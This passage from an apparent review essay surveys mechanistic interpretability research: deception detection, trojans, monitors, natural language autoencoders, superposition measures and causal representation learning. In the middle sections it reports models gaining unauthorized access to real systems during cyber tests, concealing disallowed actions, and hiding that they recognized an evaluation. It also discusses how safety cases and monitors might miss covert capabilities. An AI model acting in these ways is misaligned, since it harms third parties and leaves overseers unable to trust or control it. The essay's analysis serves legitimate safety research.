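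The most ambitious proposal, which the review takes from John Wentworth, is to redirect a model's goals. Suppose a network contains a planner that takes a goal as input, and also a representation of human values. A developer who found both could set the planner's goal to that representation. Bereska and Gavves write that this "may be a trivial way to achieve alignment". It would be trivial only if the planner and its goal were separate parts. If a model plans through thousands of overlapping habits, there is no single goal to replace. Its representation of human values might also be only a prediction of what people say they value.

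These benefits require very different amounts of understanding. A single well-supported discovery is enough to confirm a risk, while a monitor has to work reliably across many situations. Redirecting a model's goals takes a nearly complete account of how it plans.

Bereska and Gavves concede that even a complete account of how models work would help less with systemic risks, such as misaligned economic structures or new evolutionary dynamics among AI systems. If many companies each hand decisions to well-behaved models and people gradually lose influence over the economy, someone inspecting any one model may find nothing wrong. They therefore recommend research on governance and complex systems alongside interpretability. They add that a researcher's opinion of the field largely depends on which of these dangers the researcher thinks is more likely.

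The research could also do harm. It could speed up AI capabilities, and the review gives examples of this happening: architectures inspired by the study of induction circuits, efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens, and scaling laws. The last example is doubtful, because researchers found the scaling laws the review cites by training models of many sizes and comparing their errors, without looking inside them. A method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model can also remove politically inconvenient knowledge, and a tool that finds a model's weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders. People who overestimate interpretability tools may trust a system they shouldn't, or neglect other safety work.

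### The obstacles and the four proposed directions

Some of the obstacles the review describes come from how researchers work. They tend to present their most convincing examples, and they test many methods only on toy models. Bereska and Gavves borrow the term "streetlight interpretability" for this, after the habit of searching where the light is best. The phenomena that matter for safety may appear only in larger models and more realistic settings.

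Scale is an obstacle because interpretability methods have to handle larger models, harder tasks and a wider range of behavior at an affordable cost. People can't examine trillions of weights by hand, so researchers need to automate the work and then check the explanations the automated tools produce. Bereska and Gavves leave open whether more capable models will become easier to understand or rely more on concepts foreign to people.

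Interpretability is also harder because models change. A deployed model learns from its context and alters its surroundings, so an analysis done before release may not describe how it behaves a month later. Self-repair inside the network adds to the difficulty. Optimization may also make a network's internals harder to read, either as a side effect of training or because a capable model comes to mislead the tools used to study it. Bereska and Gavves conclude that methods should work even in the worst case, and note that current methods often fail even when nothing is working against them.

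They propose four directions for the field:

- **Clearer concepts.** Researchers should test assumptions such as the linear representation hypothesis and use the established vocabulary of machine learning. What the field calls superposition, for example, overlaps with the older idea of distributed representations.
- **Standards.** The field needs benchmarks with known answers, and tests on inputs unlike those a method was developed on. It should also keep to the norm of not advancing capabilities.
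- **Scaling.** Automated methods should cover larger models and more complex behavior.
- **Wider scope.** Researchers should study networks during training, combine work on small parts with analysis from the top down, and look at vision models and models trained by reinforcement learning.

Setting standards is especially hard for deception because researchers have no confirmed natural cases to test a detector on. The review suggests practicing on trojans, hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a model and that a particular input triggers. Researchers know which behavior was planted, so they can count how often a method finds it. But a trojan usually changes behavior at once, while deception may develop gradually and at first stay entirely internal. A good score on trojans is therefore only weak evidence that a method would catch a deceptive model.

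Sharkey and his co-authors, who included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, discussed many of the same topics a year later. They wrote more about how to apply the methods to particular goals and about the social and political problems surrounding the field. Their list of open problems suggests that the main obstacles of 2024 remained in 2025.

### Models trained as agents

The review says that researchers lacked evidence of deception as an emergent capability in models of the time, apart from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also describes the best ones as "prediction-trained" and relatively safe. That description was questionable even in 2024. In a footnote to *Taming Simulators*, the same authors had declined to count GPT-4 as a pure prediction model because OpenAI had trained it further with human feedback, which by their own account creates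 agents.

Since then developers have trained models to carry out long tasks with tools, and some of these models have caused real harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar events and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as severe.

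A model that attacks a real system after being told that everything is simulated may simply be mistaken. That explanation is less plausible in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

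These incidents support the review's warning about reinforcement learning and make its reassurance about current systems out of date. They are not in themselves evidence of deception. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, which is closer to deception. But this does not establish deceptive alignment, which requires a model to hide a lasting goal of its own, because a model may conceal a forbidden shortcut only to complete its task.

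In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. The second claim supports much of the rest of the report's argument, because if models can't hide misbehavior well, the absence of observed misbehavior is good evidence that little exists.

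The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

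METR's criticism covers the whole safety argument, of which interpretability is only a part. But interpretability should be able to reveal whether a model has covert capabilities, because that depends on what the model computes without showing it. At present, it is much better at finding such capabilities than at ruling them out. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little", a remark that Henry (2026) quotes with approval in *Whatever the Odds*.

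How much a negative result reassures us depends on the tool's detection rate. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned, and a tool detects half of the misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. A positive result then means the model is misaligned, but a negative result lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. If the tool detected nine in ten misaligned models, the probability would fall to about 1%. Nobody can measure the detection rate without confirmed cases of natural deception.

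### The turn toward nearer-term tools

Two leading interpretability teams have given up full explanation as their main aim. Google DeepMind's team did so first, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced a change from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which starts from a concrete safety problem and measures progress with experiments. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it weakens any safety case built on good behavior in tests.

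Anthropic's team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved from trying to explain models fully toward work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that full explanation has proved difficult. Another is that developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and that reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators of incidents like those above also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

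The most promising of the newer tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of active features. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

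This comes close to fulfilling the hope expressed in the review for evidence about a model's internal state that its output did not contain. But the training directly rewards only a description from which the second model can rebuild the vector, whether or not that description is true or understandable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. They also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and automated investigators did better with it than without it. That test has the same limitation as the tests with trojans. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind as a basis for monitors in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

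In their survey of November 2026, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think that methods based on behavior, including human feedback, are not robust against failures such as deceptive alignment, which leaves a gap for interpretability to fill. But they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient to fill it, and they treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many.

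Most of the risks they list also appear in the 2024 review, including false confidence, malicious use and wasted resources. They add the risk that a method that works in the laboratory will fail in deployment. Their open problems include evaluation, scale and adversarial robustness, which Bereska and Gavves had also named. The field has made more progress on standards. It now has benchmarks, and Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for judging mechanistic claims on five dimensions.

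### The case for full reverse engineering

Supporters of the original aim can reply that nearer-term tools leave the hardest safety problem unsolved. Monitoring covers only the inputs a model receives, and testing covers only the cases someone thought to try, so neither can rule out dangerous behavior on other inputs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers can find them only by trial, and the number of possible prompts is enormous. He argues that if people could look inside a model well enough, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has.

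Partial understanding of a model can't assure us that it is safe. The review mentions "enumerative safety", which means listing everything a model represents or does and checking that nothing on the list is dangerous. A list that covers 99% of a model's features isn't enough, because a dangerous feature may be in the remaining 1%.

Some researchers at Anthropic are still working toward a complete description. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the hope of reading a network the way one reads a computer program. They focus on weights because a weight has the same direct effect in every context, including ones nobody has tested. Their main difficulty is that superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves.

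The three overlapping vectors in the toy model of superposition illustrate the problem. A later component that reads the first feature along its direction receives that feature at strength 1 and the other two at −1/2 each. Judging by the weights alone, the component depends on all three features. But if the other two never occur with the first and a ReLU removes their negative signals, the connections to them have no effect on what the network does. Turner and colleagues call a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior an interference weight. If they could reliably identify these weights, they could delete them and leave a much sparser network to read. To study them, they trained a one-layer transformer and measured how much each connection affects the output and whether it helps.

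According to Henry, Nanda thinks that no current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but that help with earlier systems would be enough to justify the investment. The work on interference weights has a separate problem, because researchers judge a connection irrelevant by its effect on ordinary data, while the argument for complete understanding is about inputs outside that data. A connection that does nothing in millions of normal sentences may matter in a prompt that an attacker has designed to exploit it, and anyone relying on a description that omits the connection would miss the attack.

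## Experiments from Gavves's group: superposition and causal variables

The review proposed connecting mechanistic interpretability with other fields, including adversarial robustness and causal representation learning. Research on adversarial robustness aims to build networks that small malicious changes to an input cannot fool, while causal representation learning aims to recover hidden variables from raw data. Gavves's group has run experiments in both fields. In each, researchers can observe only mixtures of the variables they want, so they need further information or assumptions to separate them.

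Bereska and Gavves saw a duality between interpretability and robustness. Models that are easier to interpret tend to resist attacks better, and adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, often makes the network easier to interpret. Superposition might explain this, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others, and raising any one of them by 1 raises the first feature's apparent strength by 0.1. If an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05, changing the first feature directly shifts its apparent strength by only 0.05, but changing the other 100 together shifts it by another 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. If attacks work mainly by exploiting this overlap, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

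### A measure of superposition

Testing that prediction requires a way to measure superposition in networks whose true features are unknown. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. Gavves is credited with supervising the research together with Reza Samavi of Toronto Metropolitan University. Bereska conceived the project and ran all but one of the experiments.

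The method starts by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a layer with N neurons. For each feature i in the autoencoder's dictionary, the researchers add up its activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. The result, pᵢ, is the feature's share of the layer's activity. They then calculate

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

F = e^H(p)

ψ = F/N

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, computed with natural logarithms. F is the number of "effective features", and ψ is the number of effective features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues use the term superposition when ψ is greater than 1.

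Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder finds four features. If each feature has a share of 0.25, then H = log 4, F = 4 and ψ = 2. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, then H is about 0.94, F is about 2.56 and ψ is about 1.28. Rare and weak features therefore count for less than common and strong ones. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat.

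Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference. The second example casts doubt on this. F is 2.56 there, so three neurons should be enough, but four independently varying features cannot have four perpendicular directions in three dimensions. F is better understood as a measure of how widely a layer spreads its activity over features, and Bereska and colleagues describe it in their limitations section as a proxy for complexity rather than a literal count.

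To validate the measure, the researchers trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons, with sparsity ranging from 0.001 to 0.999. Because they knew the true features, they could calculate reference values from the models' weights. They estimated superposition from sparse autoencoders alone, as they would have to in a real network, and the estimates correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights failed when they applied it to the autoencoders.

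The estimate also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In a small network trained on a logical task, F leveled off as the dictionary grew, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into ever smaller ones. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings.

They also applied the measure to several other questions, in analyses they describe as preliminary. Dropout, which the review had listed as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons, lowered F by up to half. The proposed explanation is that the network stores each feature in several neurons in case some are dropped, which leaves room for fewer features. A layer can therefore have more polysemantic neurons but less superposition.

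Another experiment progressively reduced the number of dimensions in transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. ψ rose to about 1, after which performance collapsed, probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input and superposition works only when features are sparse.

### Adversarial training and superposition

Bereska and colleagues then trained networks against attacks of increasing strength and measured how F changed. They used simple fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier. The data were handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They varied network width and the number of classes, which ranged from two to ten.

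Adversarial training increased superposition in some cases and reduced it in others. With two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes it fell by up to 60%, most of all in early layers. Harder tasks tended to lower F, while greater width tended to raise it. On MNIST, networks with only eight hidden units or filters lost features on every task, while the widest networks gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, F fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in deep ones, but the rise disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width.

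The paper describes these as two regimes. In the "abundance" regime, a network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attacks. In the "scarcity" regime, it must rely on fewer features. The overall trends with difficulty and width are statistically strong, but the explanation is tentative. Some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones, and mild adversarial training sometimes raised F while stronger training lowered it below its starting point. Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for these patterns and say that the causal link between superposition and robustness has yet to be established.

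A few months earlier, Gorton and Lewis (2025) had reached a more confident conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained toy models that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and controlled superposition by changing how often features occur. Models with more superposition were generally easier to fool, except when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per neuron. In one comparison, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one.

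Gorton and Lewis also tested a realistic case, using versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with different degrees of robustness. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately at the same sparsity, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. A layer is also easier to reconstruct when its activations vary mostly along a few directions, whether or not its features overlap less, so there is at least one other explanation, though they could think of none. They acknowledge that they relied on proxies and could not manipulate superposition directly in a real network, so adversarial examples may have other causes too.

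The two papers conflict less than they appear to. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which makes it a hard task for a network of this size, and the toy models have five times as many features as neurons. Both cases look like the scarcity regime, where Bereska and colleagues also expect a reduction. The disagreement is about easy tasks and wide networks, which Gorton and Lewis did not test.

Even there, a rise in F does not refute the idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable. F depends only on how activity is shared among features, while an attack exploits the angles between their directions. A network could gain features and still become safer if the directions an attacker can exploit moved further apart. Gorton and Lewis found that models with equal amounts of superposition can differ in robustness, and suspect the arrangement of the overlaps matters.

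The choice of inputs may also have affected the result. Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage of ResNet-18 from about 126 to 351. Bereska and colleagues combined measurements on clean and attacked inputs to calculate their trends, so part of any increase in F could come from the attacked inputs rather than a change in the network. But the attacked inputs cannot easily explain why F rose on easy tasks and fell on hard ones, because they used the same procedure for both.

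Adversarial training isn't a dependable way to remove superposition. Bereska and colleagues suggest that it may still make a network easier to understand by replacing obscure shortcuts with features closer to human concepts, but their measure cannot test this.

### The identifiability problem

A sparse autoencoder can separate mixed features only because its design assumes that they are sparse. Causal representation learning is the more general study of which assumptions make hidden variables identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to stated ambiguities such as their order or scale.

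Two independent standard Gaussian variables, x and y, show how identification can fail. Their joint density is proportional to e^(−(x² + y²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. Now define two new variables by rotating the axes 45 degrees:

u = (x + y)/√2

v = (y − x)/√2

Since u² + v² = x² + y², the new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. The same holds for every other rotation, so no amount of passive observation can show which pair is the real one. Sparse features don't have this symmetry. If usually only one of two features is active, most of the data lie along two lines, which show the features' directions.

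An intervention can also break the symmetry. If someone adds 3 to x and leaves y alone, both rotated coordinates change, with u rising by about 2.1 and v falling by the same amount. A learner who knows that the intervention affected only one variable can therefore reject u and v. But if every intervention replaces both x and y with new independent Gaussian values of equal variance, the rotated pair fits as well as before.

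### CITRIS

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022), with Gavves as last author, turns this idea into a method for video. The learner receives pairs of consecutive images and a list of the variables that someone intervened on between them, but not the variables' values, even for those on the list.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Each variable depends only on the variables one time step earlier and on independent noise, by rules that stay the same over time. No variable affects another within the same step.
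- An image contains enough information to determine all the variables behind it.
- The list of interventions is correct, and no variable's entry in it follows automatically from those of the others. If two variables only ever change hands together, or nobody intervenes on either, it may be impossible to separate them.

An encoder turns each image into a vector z, and the method learns to assign every entry of z to one causal variable or to a leftover group. It then predicts the next vector as a product of separate probabilities:

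p(zᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, Iᵗ⁺¹) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, Iᵢᵗ⁺¹)

Here zᵢ is the group of entries assigned to variable i, and Iᵢ is 1 if someone intervened on that variable and 0 otherwise. The model predicts each group using everything from the previous step but only that group's own intervention label. If the group for an object's position contained information about a lamp's color, the model would predict that group badly whenever someone changed the color. Maximizing the probability of the data therefore favors putting information about each variable in its own group.

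Lippe and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the "minimal causal variables", the parts of each variable that the interventions affect. Their example is a ball that moves freely inside one of two boxes. Interventions move it to the other box but keep its position within the box. The method can then assign which box the ball is in to the ball's position variable and put its location inside the box in the leftover group. The recovered variables therefore depend partly on which interventions are available.

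The researchers tested two versions of CITRIS on two datasets. CITRIS-VAE learns to encode images and separate the causal variables at the same time. CITRIS-NF starts with an autoencoder already trained to compress images and learns only a reversible transformation of the compressed images. One dataset showed 3D objects with seven changing factors, including position, rotation, color and shape. The other was a version of the video game Pong. The table shows the average R² between the learned and true variables, where 1 is perfect.

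| Method | Teapot only | Seven shapes | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| iVAE* | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| CITRIS-VAE | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CITRIS-NF | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The comparison with iVAE* is the most informative, because that method also receives the intervention labels but does not restrict each group to its own label. CITRIS-NF transferred fairly well to two shapes that were missing from the data it learned to separate the variables on, with an R² of 0.94. In Pong, nobody intervened on the score, and the method correctly put it in the leftover group.

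The proof describes the best possible solution, but training may not reach it. CITRIS-VAE uses an additional classifier that predicts the interventions from the learned variables. Without this classifier, the R² on the teapot data fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

These data all came from simulations in which the researchers had defined the variables and recorded every intervention. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports that CITRIS-VAE failed to recover the known factors of a simple physical system. It also failed on synthetic images of the system, so noise in the real measurements cannot fully explain the failure, and the cause remains unclear. The test did not include CITRIS-NF, the version that performed better on the 3D images.

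### Later causal work

The assumption that variables never affect each other within a time step is often unrealistic. In a video, a switch and the lamp it controls may both change between one frame and the next. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that CITRIS cannot find the correct causal graph in such cases. The group's extension iCITRIS, published at ICLR in 2023, allows these instantaneous effects but requires perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. CITRIS also accepts weaker interventions that only change how a variable responds to its causes. Another survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), notes that the guarantee for iCITRIS still covers only the parts of variables that interventions affect.

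*BISCUIT*, also from 2023, drops the requirement to know which variables an intervention affected. It uses information about an agent's actions, such as the position of a robot arm, and assumes that the agent's interaction with each variable is binary at each step. The variables must differ in when the agent interacts with them.

*Language Agents Meet Causality* (2025) connects such a causal model to a language model. It links the learned variables to verbal descriptions, so the language model can use the causal model to predict what an action would do before choosing it. The method helped most with longer plans. However, the causal model describes the agent's environment and does not explain the language model's own computation.

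Gavves also co-wrote *Mechanistic Neural Networks* (2024), which is about networks that represent data through explicit differential equations, for use in scientific modeling. "Mechanistic" here refers to the mechanism of the physical system. The paper does not reverse engineer a trained network, though its title makes it easy to mistake for interpretability work.

### Variables in the world and variables in a network

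Causal representation learning recovers variables of the world from data, whereas mechanistic interpretability looks for the variables a trained network computes with. Bereska and Gavves suggested that causal methods could reveal relationships between neurons or layers and inspire new ways to probe a model. They cited other groups' causal research, including earlier work by Sara Magliacane, a co-author of CITRIS, but not CITRIS itself.

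Interpretability researchers can intervene far more freely than a robot, which can change only what it can reach. But to use CITRIS, they need to know which hidden variable an intervention affected, and inside a network they know only which neuron they changed. If a layer stores "cat" along (1, 1) and "car" along (1, −1), changing either neuron alters both features. In the theorem's terms, every such change is a joint intervention, which may fail to separate two variables.

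CITRIS also requires that an observation determine the hidden variables, but superposition can discard information. In the toy model with three features and two dimensions, the compressed vector is zero both when no feature is active and when all three are equally active. Treating successive layers as time steps would also violate the theorem's assumption that the same rules apply at every step, because each layer has its own weights.

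The general reasoning carries over better than the theorem. Researchers can change the input instead of a neuron, using pairs of texts that differ in certain concepts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between such pairs. Under the method's assumptions, they provably recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. According to the paper, the practical question is whether those assumptions hold when people use the method.

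*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models how concepts in a language model's activations affect later concepts and constrain others at the same moment. It keeps these relationships linear so that the computation remains feasible. The method recovered known structures in synthetic data as large as the activations of real language models. It also found interpretable patterns in real activations, but there was no known answer to check them against.

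Even a valid guarantee would not show that the network uses the recovered variable. Researchers would still need activation patching to find out, as with probes.

*Position* (2026) calls on mechanistic interpretability researchers to disclose the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. Bereska and colleagues already disclose similar assumptions for their measure of superposition, although they do not present it as proof of a cause. They state that the measure assumes that features are linear directions that contribute independently, and that real networks systematically violate these assumptions.
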